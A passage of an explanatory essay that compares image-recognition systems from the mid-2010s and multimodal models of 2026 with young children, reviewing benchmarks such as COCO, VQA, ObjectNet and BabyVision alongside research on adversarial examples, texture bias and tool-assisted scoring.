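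Kaiming He and colleagues won the 2015 contest with 59.0% on the looser measure and 37.4% on the standard one. They compared their system only with other programs, so these figures have no human counterpart. Much of the loss on the standard measure came from boxes that were roughly in the right place, so 37.4% does not mean the program missed nearly two thirds of the objects. The looser measure is fairer for comparison with a child, who points at things without measuring them, but 59.0% still leaves a lot of room for mistakes.

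The same group also reported results by category on PASCAL VOC, an older and easier test with 20 categories. Its system scored 94.2% for cats and 93.9% for dogs, but only 66.8% for chairs, the lowest score. Potted plants and tables were the next lowest. Chairs may have been harder because they vary widely in shape and are usually half hidden behind tables and people. They are also the first thing Brooks mentions when he describes what a two-year-old can recognise. COCO remained a standard test of detection for years, and later systems passed the 2015 scores by a wide margin.

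### Describing a picture

COCO also hosted a captioning contest in the spring of 2015. Google's entry, which shared first place with one from Microsoft Research, joined two networks together. As Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in *Show and Tell*, explain, a convolutional network first turned the photograph into a list of numbers. A second network, of a type then common in machine translation, took those numbers and produced the caption one word at a time. At each step it gave every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the picture and the words so far, so the probability of a whole caption is a product:

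*p*(caption | picture) = *p*(word 1 | picture) × *p*(word 2 | picture, word 1) × …

The software extended the few most promising partial captions at the same time and kept the finished caption with the highest total score. Its caption for one photograph changed from a brown bear swimming in the water, in the first version of the program, to two brown bears sitting on rocks, in the contest entry.

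Human judges rated the 15 most promising entries and a set of captions written by people. The table shows the highest score that any of the five leading programs received on each of the five measures.

| What the judges rated | Best program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Captions at least as good as a human caption | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| Captions that passed as human | 32.2% | 67.5% |
| Correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.15 | 4.84 |
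| Amount of detail, from 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Captions similar to a human description | 23.4% | 35.2% |

Only the first two measures decided the winner. People don't reach 100% on them because judges often preferred one person's caption to another's, or took a human caption for a machine's. The programs scored a little under half as high as people on these measures. The programs did better on correctness, which suggests that mistakes like Li's program taking a toothbrush for a baseball bat weren't typical.

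Automatic scoring also put Google's program first, but it ranked the human captions lower than the judges did. One common score, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words in a caption also appear in captions that people wrote for the same picture. The human captions came 13th out of 16 on one version of BLEU, and third on the most favourable of the four automatic scores. A program that always writes the most expected sentence will match more captions than a person who notices something unusual. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80% of their first program's top captions appeared word for word in its training material, and tuning the search reduced this to 60%. The program could often choose a suitable existing sentence from a rough idea of the scene, which takes less vision than the fluent captions suggest.

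The programs in this contest did much worse than adults, but no three-year-olds took part. A small child's caption, such as "doggy on the bed", would probably lose to an adult's most of the time too. Researchers kept using the COCO captions to train and compare programs, mostly with automatic scores because human judges are slow and cost money.

### Answering questions about a picture

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, argued that captioning was too easy because a program could do it adequately with a coarse impression of the scene and some statistics about words. In their alternative, Visual Question Answering, a program receives a picture and a question such as "What color is the shoe?" or "How many zebras are there?" and must give a short answer. They told the question writers to imagine a smart robot that could already name and locate everything in the picture, and to write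 questions that would stump it.

Ten other people answered each question, and a program's answer earned credit according to how many of them had given the same one:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

If two of the ten people answered "tan", that answer earns two thirds of a point, and three or more matches earn a full point. By this measure, people scored 83.30% and the best program scored 58.16%. People fell short of 100% partly because answers had to match exactly, so "happy" did not count as a match for "joyful".

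The gap is larger than it looks, because a program could earn much of its score without the picture. Answering "yes" to every question scored nearly 30%. A program that received only the question scored about 50%, because it had learned facts such as that bananas are usually yellow. Adding the picture raised the score by only seven or eight points. The best program did about as well as people who had read a one-sentence caption but had not seen the picture. Those people scored 57.47% on a smaller sample.

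Agrawal and colleagues also made the only direct comparison with a child's age in any of these benchmarks. They asked crowd workers how old a person would have to be to answer each of 10,000 questions. The workers thought that children of three or four could answer 15.3% of them, and that 39.7% needed a child of five to eight. The researchers estimated from these judgements that their best program performed as well as a child of 4.74 years. If that is right, machines had surpassed Li's three-year-old by 2015.

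The estimate is weak evidence, however. No child answered any of the questions, and the researchers warn that the ages reflect what adults believe about children. The results for some kinds of question are also hard to reconcile with the estimate. On questions beginning "How many", one of their programs scored 43.8% without the picture and 40.3% with it, while people who saw the picture scored 86.3%. On questions beginning "Is there", the program scored about 86% either way, probably because people mostly ask about things that are there. Crowd workers judged that a three- or four-year-old could answer some questions of both kinds, including the one about the zebras. A child would answer them by looking at the picture, but having the picture did not meaningfully improve the program's scores on either kind.

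According to the AI Index (2021), Visual Question Answering became a yearly contest that used a larger second version of the data, with 1.1 million questions, and reached its fifth edition in 2020.

By 2016, a machine could tell one breed of dog from another far better than any three-year-old. It described scenes much less well than adults and probably less well than a three-year-old, though the evidence for the comparison with a three-year-old is indirect, and Li remarked that the two were roughly equal. Premise 2 concerns child-level recognition, which is a different ability from both of these. None of the benchmarks scored drawings or odd views separately, so a program could do very well on all of them and still fail to recognize a drawing of a chair.

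## Where those systems failed and a child would not

The contests mostly used ordinary photographs, so evidence for the second premise has to come from other kinds of picture. From 2013 onwards, researchers altered, cropped or repainted photographs, or took new ones of objects in odd positions, and networks that did well on ImageNet often failed on them. The best-known experiments on texture and oddly placed objects date from 2018 and 2019, but they tested ImageNet-trained networks of the type that had won the contests, so they still count as evidence about the systems of the mid-2010s.

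### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made them for AlexNet by searching for the smallest change to a photograph that would make the network give a particular wrong label. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet labeled every altered picture an ostrich. Over 64 examples, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That is less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which people can hardly see.

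The direction of the change matters much more than its size. In tests on handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 made one small network misread every digit in its training set, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, about half the answers were still right. Altered pictures often fooled other networks too, even some trained on separate examples. The share of pictures made for one digit classifier that also fooled another ranged from 2% to 87%. An attacker can therefore prepare pictures on his own network that have some chance of fooling one he has never had access to.

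Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how such tiny changes could add up. Consider a single unit that multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds the results. If *x* is the picture, *w* the weights and *d* the change to the picture, the output is

*w*·(*x* + *d*) = *w*·*x* + *w*·*d*

Suppose the attacker may change each number by at most ε. He does the most damage by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, because every change then pushes the output the same way. If the picture contains *n* numbers and the average size of a weight is *m*, the output shifts by

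*w*·*d* = ε × *m* × *n*

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. With an ε of 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the score shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or 10.5. In a typical simple classifier, adding 10.5 to a label's score would raise its probability from 0.1% to about 97%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03.

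Software that trains a deep network calculates how each weight affects the error. To make such networks fail, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated how each pixel affects the error, then moved every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that increased it. A step size (ε) of 0.007 was enough to change GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. They changed handwritten digits much more, though people could still read them easily. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

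The method clearly works, but the explanation for why it works is disputed. If deep networks failed because they behave like one large sum, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region, where the network's output changes in a straight line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two pictures lie in different regions, and that the output bends more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The formula is exact for a single unit, but it doesn't fully explain why a deep network fails.

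Training can reduce the problem. When Goodfellow and colleagues added newly generated adversarial digits to the training data, the error on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training with random noise made almost no difference. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix wrote in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the known defences could not fully protect a network. The weakness has outlasted the networks of that period. After more than a decade of proposed attacks and defences, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes adversarial pictures that look identical to the originals.

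Altered pictures can fool people too. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and others in which such alterations made people worse at recognizing pictures shown very briefly. A glimpse is arguably the right comparison, because these networks process a picture in a single pass and a person can't do much more in a glimpse. The definition of child-level recognition used here also gives the child and the machine the same viewing time, so a three-year-old might fail as well when exposures are very short.

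This shows that human vision isn't immune, but the effect in people depends on their having to look quickly. A child who is unsure can look for longer or from another angle, whereas a network of this kind gives the same answer however many times it processes the same picture.

### Patterns labelled with near certainty

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images without starting from a photograph. Their program made random changes to a collection of images and ran the results through a version of AlexNet. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, it kept the image with the highest probability so far for that category, and it repeated the process for thousands of generations.

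When the program changed each pixel separately, the images looked like television static and mostly failed to fool the network. After 20,000 generations, the median probability the network gave the intended label was about 22%, although it was at least 99% certain about the images for 45 categories. A second version built images from mathematical functions that produce symmetry and repetition. Within 5,000 generations, its median probability reached 88%, about the same as for real photographs, but people who didn't know the intended label would not have recognised the objects.

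The patterns shared some features with the objects the network named. The "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues note that people can often see the reason for a label once they know it. So a child who had to pick the closest of 1,000 labels might also choose "starfish", but she would not claim to be certain. The network had no label for "none of these", so it had to divide its probability among the 1,000 categories. It could have spread that probability thinly, but it gave nearly all of it to one label.

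Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because training teaches a network only to separate the categories. The network divides up all possible images, and real photographs occupy a small part of the space it assigns to each category. An image can lie deep inside the "starfish" region, far from any boundary, without resembling a photograph of a starfish. A model that also estimated how likely an image was to occur could discount strange ones, but the models of that type available in 2014 could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

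They also tried adding a category for fooling images and retraining the network. For handwritten digits, 15 rounds of this did not help, and the program kept finding new images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. Retraining worked better on ImageNet, where the median confidence for newly bred images fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network seems partly to have learned the style of the images. It assigned 45 of 70 other computer-generated images to the new category, even though people could recognise what those images showed. Averaging the outputs of three different networks did not solve the problem either, as the program still found images for 231 of the 1,000 categories with at least 90% confidence.

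High confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether one of these networks is right. An operator who accepted only high-confidence answers and sent the rest to a person would still accept the wrong answers to the fooling images.

### Crops that differ by a few pixels

People's recognition can also fail abruptly when they see too little of an object. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, using small patches of pictures. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Digital Baby Project's Aim*, more than 14,000 people, mostly online, viewed 3,553 patches of things such as horses, eagles and eyeglasses. If at least half of the viewers recognised a patch, the researchers tested five slightly smaller or blurrier versions of it. They stopped at a "minimal image", a patch that people could recognise but whose five reduced versions they could not.

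The recognition rate falls from 93% to 3% between one pair of patches in Ullman's *Minimal Images Class*, a set of lecture slides. The size of such a drop is called the recognition gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models of the time. The models also did worse than people on the patches overall. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision depends on features and processes that the models lacked. Ullman suggested to IEEE Spectrum that the brain stores a model of each kind of object and goes back to the picture to check for the details it expects.

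The comparison was lopsided, however, because the researchers had chosen the patches by finding the point at which people fail. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes a fairer test, in which a program searched for the smallest crops that a particular network could recognise. The network's recognition gap on those crops was 0.99. The two gaps are not quite the same quantity, since the human gap is a difference between shares of people and the network's is a difference in its confidence. Still, the result shows that machines can also lose recognition suddenly, though at different points from people.

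Srivastava and colleagues found that a tiny change to a crop can change a network's answer even when most of the picture is visible. They took 500 ImageNet photographs and gave three well-known networks every possible square crop of various sizes. They called a crop fragile if moving it by one pixel, or trimming two pixels from its side, changed the network's answer from right to wrong or the reverse. ResNet, the type that won the ImageNet competition in 2015, did worst. For crops with sides 80% as long as the picture's shorter side, almost one in 50 was fragile. At 20%, almost four in 50 were. People can barely tell the two versions of such a crop apart, and they recognise both about equally often.

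This is better evidence for premise 2 than the original result. A child may fail to name a tiny piece of a horse, as adults do, but it is hard to imagine her changing her mind about a nearly complete photograph because one row of pixels is missing. The failures didn't require tampering with the photographs, so they could also happen by accident when a camera moves slightly. More varied training pictures and standard methods against memorisation made fragile crops less common, but many remained.

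### Surface and shape

Small children rely heavily on shape when they name things. To test whether networks do the same, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared people with four networks introduced between 2012 and 2015. The researchers started with 160 photographs of single objects that all four networks labelled correctly. On black silhouettes of the same objects, the networks' accuracy fell well below people's, and it fell further behind when only the edges remained.

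That might have happened because the networks had never trained on silhouettes. The next test used 1,280 pictures with natural-looking surfaces that contradicted their shapes, like the elephant-skinned cat in the Bern experiment with children. People had the same brief glimpse and the same number of categories to choose from, and nobody told them whether to attend to shape or surface. The table includes only answers that matched either the shape or the surface.

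| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Some of the pictures were hard for everyone, and a cat with an elephant's skin has no correct label. The result shows whether a viewer relies on shape or texture, and it helps explain why the networks did poorly on silhouettes, which show only shape.

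ImageNet seems to be much of the cause. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not learn how they fitted together. A patch that small can show fur but not the outline of a dog. The network still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. If a network can score that well from small patches, training on ImageNet gives it little reason to learn shape.

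To make networks rely more on shape, the researchers repainted every training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept most of the outlines but removed the textures that had identified the objects. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary photographs. It also handled almost every kind of distortion they tested better, with blur as the exception. A version trained on both sets, then further trained on ordinary photographs alone, was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network. Much of the texture bias therefore came from the training pictures and could be corrected.

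The Bern experiment showed that larger collections of ordinary pictures did not remove the problem. Training on drawings helps only up to a point. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that networks can learn some relations between parts when pictures offer little texture, but even for sketches, the features they needed covered at most about 4% to 5% of the image. Researchers are still trying to give convolutional networks a preference for shape, as the title of *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) shows.

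Philip Kellman, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives an everyday example in Kellman Lab's *Challenges for AI visual recognition*, a radio interview. He says that when the networks are shown a glass ornament shaped like a horse, they label it a hook or a corkscrew. They recognise photographs of real horses because the coat and the surroundings help.

The results on shape are the strongest evidence that machines of the mid-2010s lacked child-level recognition, which includes recognizing silhouettes and drawings as well as photographs. Toddlers recognize familiar things about equally well in silhouettes and photographs, whereas these networks did much worse on silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues did not test three-year-olds, so this comparison combines two separate experiments, but both support the same conclusion.

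### Household objects in odd positions

Brooks's two-year-old can recognise a chair in any position, including one lying on its side. Photographs on the internet usually show chairs upright, from the front and in rooms where chairs belong, so a network trained on them can learn to associate chairs with that view and setting.

Barbu and colleagues introduced ObjectNet in 2019 to try to remove such habits from the test. They asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, and specified how to turn the object, where to stand and which room to use. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes the objects as common, movable and neither fragile nor dangerous. ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, and these contain 18,574 pictures. The licence forbids researchers to fine-tune their models on the pictures, to prevent them from tailoring a network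 to the test. The best networks scored about 40% to 45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the pictures a system was trained on and those it is given in use. Nobody altered the pixels, and the networks had been trained on all the categories. The objects were also the kind a small child sees every day.

Part of the fall may instead come from the number of objects in each picture. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) point out that ImageNet pictures often show a single object, while ObjectNet pictures tend to show several. A network that must give one label to a picture of a kitchen counter may name the kettle when the official answer is the teapot. Both papers argue that Barbu and colleagues should have cut out each object first or used a program designed to find objects in a scene.

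The criticism correctly describes what the networks were trained to do, but it matters less for the comparison with a child, who has to recognize a chair in its surroundings. Clutter and odd angles are part of the task that Brooks had in mind. Children find them harder too, so a three-year-old would probably also score lower on ObjectNet than on tidy photographs, though the experiment doesn't show by how much. The results do show that an ImageNet score overstated what a network could do in an ordinary home. Networks trained on much larger and more varied collections later regained much of the lost accuracy, as they did on the distorted pictures in Bern.

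### Average accuracy and reliability

The caption program that Vinyals and colleagues built for Google beat people on some automatic scores, but human judges rated its captions clearly worse than those written by people. These averages don't show how bad a single mistake could be. The program captioned a photograph of a parking sign covered in stickers as a refrigerator filled with food and drinks.

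A preference for texture would explain this error, though nobody has shown that it was the cause. A cluster of small, bright labels looks rather like a full refrigerator shelf when viewed patch by patch. A three-year-old might not know what a parking sign is, but she would be very unlikely to mistake a flat sign on a pole for a refrigerator.

In June 2015, Google Photos, which sorted users' pictures by content, labelled photographs of the software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend, both of them Black, as gorillas. This mistake, in a product people were already using, was much more serious than the caption, which harmed nobody. Google apologised and stopped the software from using the label. That prevented the insult from happening again, but it didn't make the software any better at telling people from apes.

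In an accuracy score, this mistake counts exactly as much as confusing two breeds of terrier. A measure of reliability has to include what each kind of mistake costs:

expected cost = sum over all kinds of error of (how often it happens × how much harm it does)

When an error could kill someone, the rate of the worst errors matters far more than the average error rate. Suppose one program misreads 36 pictures in every 1,000, as the best ImageNet entry of 2015 did, and each mistake does one unit of harm, for a total of 36. A second program misreads only ten, but one of those mistakes does 1,000 units of harm and the other nine do one each. The second program is more accurate, but it does 1,009 units of harm.

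Rare errors are also hard to rule out by testing. If a program makes no mistake of a certain kind in *N* randomly chosen tests, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate of that mistake, with 95% confidence, at about 3/*N*. A program with no such mistakes on 100,000 test pictures could therefore still make 30 per million, or 30,000 in a service that handles a billion photographs. This limit also assumes that the pictures in use resemble those in the test, which ObjectNet shows is often untrue. An adversary can raise the error rate further by choosing pictures on which the program fails and presenting them as often as he likes.

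Human supervision is a weak safeguard against such errors. Networks and people tend to misread different pictures, so a supervisor who checks the cases that look difficult to her will often check the wrong ones. Copies of one network also share its mistakes, so a thousand cameras running the same program will all misread the same sign, and comparing their answers won't reveal the problem.

Small children are not reliable in this sense either. The youngest children in Bern missed most of the clocks, and a network trained on thousands of clocks might well have done better. But children mostly make mistakes that adults expect, such as failing to recognize an unfamiliar clock, and adults seldom let anything important depend on a child's answer.

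## How today's models do on tests given to children

The second premise is about the machines of the mid-2010s. It counts against today's machines only if they also fall short of a three-year-old. Today's machines work differently from the networks that won the ImageNet contests. Most leading systems are now multimodal models, which are large language models (neural networks trained to continue text) that also accept pictures. Software divides a picture into small squares and converts them into lists of numbers called visual tokens. The language model processes these with the tokens for words, then writes its answer. It has no fixed list of labels, so people can ask it anything about a picture.

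In 2026 several research groups tested today's models on puzzles for children. The models did badly at first, but on the best-known set the top score rose from about 50% to about 90% in six months. Part of that rise comes from a change in the test conditions. Few of the puzzles have much to do with naming objects.

### Puzzles from children's books

For *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that depend on sight and need little language or knowledge. They took about 100 examples from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar pictures. Annotators wrote a question for each suitable picture and explained how to reach the answer. The team kept a question only if two independent experts agreed on it.

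The 388 remaining questions fall into four categories. Fine-grained discrimination means telling nearly identical figures apart, and visual tracking means following a line through a tangle or a maze. Spatial perception includes counting the blocks in a stack, some of them hidden. Visual pattern recognition means working out how a series of shapes continues. About a third of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require the model to supply its own answer.

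Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, answered every question and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 34.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 14.2%. The table shows some of the tasks.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a figure to its shadow | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% |
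| Find identical figures | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| See which things a line connects | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Get through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count the blocks in a stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Choose how a solid looks from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

In the shadow task, the model has to choose the one outline that fits exactly. This differs from the silhouette test in the definition of child-level recognition, where a child shown the silhouette of a dog only has to say "dog".

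Chen and colleagues compared the models with children of different ages on only 20 questions. They tested 20 children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from a single school, who had one 45-minute lesson to answer. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

On a 20-question test, 20 points is four questions. A model that can answer half of all such questions would typically score about 11 points above or below 50% on a random 20 of them (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11). The children answered the same 20 questions, which makes the comparison fairer, but a different set might have produced quite a different gap.

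By January 2026, one model had outscored three-year-olds on a test meant to expose what machines can't see. That model scored 20 points below the six-year-olds, so the three-year-olds must have missed more than a fifth of the questions, even if the six-year-olds made no mistakes. These results suggest that three-year-olds don't solve such tasks effortlessly, although Chen and colleagues write that they do. Some of the three-year-olds' mistakes may have come from misunderstanding the questions or from tiredness, since 45 minutes is a long time for a child that age to sit a test.

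### Losing track of a line

In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The cup belongs in the blue bin, the newspaper in the yellow and the core in the green. Gemini 3 Pro Preview swapped the cup and the core because it switched from one line to another at some crossing. According to its written reasoning, the cup's line goes left, curves down around the outside of the tangle, runs along the bottom and comes up at the green bin, while the core's line goes left and then down into the blue one. The model then correctly assigned the newspaper to the only bin left, which required no tracing.

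Even a small chance of switching to the wrong line matters when there are many crossings. A model that has a 95% chance of staying on the correct line at each crossing has only about a 60% chance of getting through ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Chen and colleagues blame what they call the verbalization bottleneck. They argue that a model turns a picture into something like language before reasoning about it, and loses whatever can't be put into words. A phrase like "a red car on a road" captures most of what matters about some pictures, but words can't convey the exact path of a curve through a crossing, which a person can follow by eye.

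Some of their results fit this explanation. The models did relatively well on logical patterns, where the rule is easy to state. But Chen and colleagues also tested programs that answer by drawing on the picture, which should have done better if words were the whole problem. The best of them, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3% of 280 adapted questions and none of the mazes or line-connecting puzzles. The scores aren't directly comparable, because a drawn route had to match the correct one exactly. Still, the ability to draw was clearly not enough. The models' written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of what went wrong, since it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

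### From 50% to 90%

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI published much higher scores in *Kimi K3* (2026), its announcement of a new model. It gives BabyVision scores of 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3 itself, all close to the adults' 94.1%. Some of BabyVision's creators work at Moonshot, so this is not an outside check, although the table places two competitors' models ahead of the company's own.

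In Moonshot's tests the models could write and run Python programs. A program can enlarge one corner of a picture, or subtract one figure from another to leave only the differences. It can also trace a line by starting at one pixel and collecting neighbouring pixels of the same colour until it reaches the other end. If the lines differ in colour, this solves a tangle without anything seeing the line as a whole. In January the models had only the picture and the question, so the 49.7% and the 90.5% are not directly comparable.

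Moonshot reports BabyVision scores only with Python. In *ResVision*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K3 without tools in November, and it averaged 55.1% over three runs. That is about 30 points below Moonshot's score for the same model and only about five above Gemini's score in January. The two groups used different settings, so Python may not account for the whole difference. But when Zhan and colleagues varied the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, Kimi K3's score changed by only about three points. Neither group reports scores without tools for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and either model could score higher than Kimi K3 under those conditions.

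### Enlarging the picture

Zhan and colleagues traced part of the trouble to a stage before the language model has done anything. Each visual token has to summarise a patch of the picture, and very fine detail within the patch tends to disappear. For a pattern of stripes, the number of stripes in each token is

stripes per token = *p* × *f* / *s*

where *p* is the width of the patch in pixels, *f* is the number of stripes per pixel and *s* is how many times someone has enlarged the picture. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a simple mathematical readout could recover patterns from the finished tokens only up to about 0.77 stripes per token. Suppose a patch is 32 pixels wide and the stripes repeat every 16 pixels. Each token then has to hold two stripes, which is too many. Enlarging the picture 2.6 times brings this down to 0.77, but the model then has to process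 nearly seven times as many tokens (2.6² ≈ 6.8).

The researchers wrote software that measures how much fine detail a picture contains and resizes it accordingly. They also tested the models with a tool for requesting close-ups. In a separate experiment with 50 BabyVision pictures, the Qwen model correctly placed a detail in the scene 72% of the time when it received the whole picture with the close-up, but only 40% to 58% when it received an enlarged close-up alone. The full method therefore sends the resized picture again with every close-up. The table gives the BabyVision scores.

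| Model | Original picture | Resized picture | Original picture, close-ups | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55.1% | 74.1% | 59.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2% | 70.9% | 56.6% | 77.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5% | 60.1% | 51.6% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 48.5% | 42.6% | 59.4% |

Zhan and colleagues are promoting their own method, and it helped most on BabyVision. Across all 29 tests they ran, the full method added only about four points on average. But resizing added 15 to 24 points on BabyVision without any tools, and it is a simple change that other groups can check.

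The model solves many more of the puzzles when the picture is enlarged. The verbalization bottleneck does not easily explain this, because an enlarged picture contains no new information and the model still has to put its answer into words. Some of the failures in January may therefore have come from detail that the tokens did not capture properly.

Another experiment, however, gives the bottleneck explanation some support. Zhan and colleagues placed six to 20 objects in a strip that covered ten tokens. A simple classifier trained on the tokens recovered the right number every time, so the tokens contained the information needed to count the objects. The language model counted correctly at least 93% of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, 27% of the time when the numbers were equal, and never when there were more objects. The errors therefore arose between the tokens and the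 answer, as Chen and colleagues had supposed, but the experiment doesn't show that translation into words caused them.

Whether these aids are fair in a comparison with children depends on whether a child can do something similar. Enlarging the picture helps a model in much the same way that leaning closer to the page helps a child who can't make out a small figure. No child can compare pixel values as a program does. Such a program is useful for solving the puzzle, but its success is weaker evidence of what the model can see.

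The children in the BabyVision study had 45 minutes for 20 questions, or 135 seconds each, while Kimi K3 took an average of about 250 seconds per question over five visual tests, even without tools. It also did worse with less reasoning. With the full method, it scored 80.8% on BabyVision at its highest reasoning setting and 58.1% at its lowest. The definition of child-level recognition gives the child and the machine the same viewing time, so a model that needs four minutes wouldn't meet it.

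### Practice on similar puzzles

Models may also have improved because companies trained them on puzzles of this type. Chen and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and 1,400 new puzzles collected in much the same way as the originals. The model made ten attempts at each puzzle, and the training software adjusted its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. About three days of training raised its BabyVision score from 13.1% to 17.9%.

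The gain was uneven. The score almost doubled on completing flat patterns, from 23.3% to 45.0%, but fell on visual tracking, from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues think this is because the training encourages longer written reasoning, which helps little with following a line.

A gain of five points is far too small to explain a rise of 40. But that gain came from training a small model on a small collection of puzzles, and a large company could train on far more. BabyVision's questions have also been public since January, so later models' training data may include some of them. In either case, a high score could reflect practice with these particular puzzles, and the model might do much worse on a different kind of visual task. The published scores don't show how much of the rise comes from practice, how much from Python and how much from better vision.

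### Harder puzzles

Results on other puzzles can help show whether a model had only practised for BabyVision, because such practice shouldn't improve its scores much elsewhere. ZeroBench is a set of 100 questions about pictures, designed to be too hard for any model of early 2025. It isn't a test for children, but Moonshot ran it both with and without Python, which makes it a better guide to the effect of tools. Claude Fable 5 scored 23% without Python and 46% with it, GPT-5.6 Sol 17% and 35%, and Kimi K3 23% and 41%. Moonshot used the same questions and scoring rule both times, so the comparison suggests that tools can roughly double a score on hard visual puzzles.

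The scoring rule is generous. Each model had five attempts at each question and earned the point if any of them was right. If a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of earning the point is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

If *p* is 10%, that comes to 41%. Kimi K3 scored 13.3% on ZeroBench without tools when Zhan and colleagues averaged single attempts, compared with 23% under Moonshot's rule.

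Scores have kept rising since July. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a news report from November 2026, gives ZeroBench scores of 63% for Moonshot's newer model, 61% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't mention the scoring rule or whether the models had tools, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is real. According to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the results for the new model are Moonshot's own and nobody had independently checked them.

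The July table gives another reason not to treat 90% on BabyVision as a sign that machine vision is complete. None of the five models scored above 59.7% on PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's in-house test of basic visual abilities. The company published no human score for it, so it is unknown how a child would do.

### Six-year-olds and older

Two other groups compared models with older children. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ten tasks, each with 50 multiple-choice questions. The tasks include reading a clock, fitting a jigsaw piece, finding a shape hidden among crossing lines, and finding numbers in order in a scrambled grid. The researchers combined the results into scores for six visual abilities. Three children aged six or seven averaged 95.3 out of 100, compared with 67.3 for GPT-5 and 65.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models with public weights scored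 below 40.

| Ability | Children | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a line or sequence | 95.8 | 48.0 | 50.7 |
| Concentrating despite distractions | 95.1 | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Judging spatial relations | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| Completing partial figures | 95.3 | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Telling details apart | 95.5 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Visual memory | 96.4 | 82.0 | 81.3 |

Three children are too few to represent an age group. They scored 93.8 on the tasks that include reading a clock, a skill that many six-year-olds are still learning, so they may have been unusually able. Their scores do show that some children of this age find the puzzles easy. The models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old. They came out in 2025, before the models that did much better on BabyVision.

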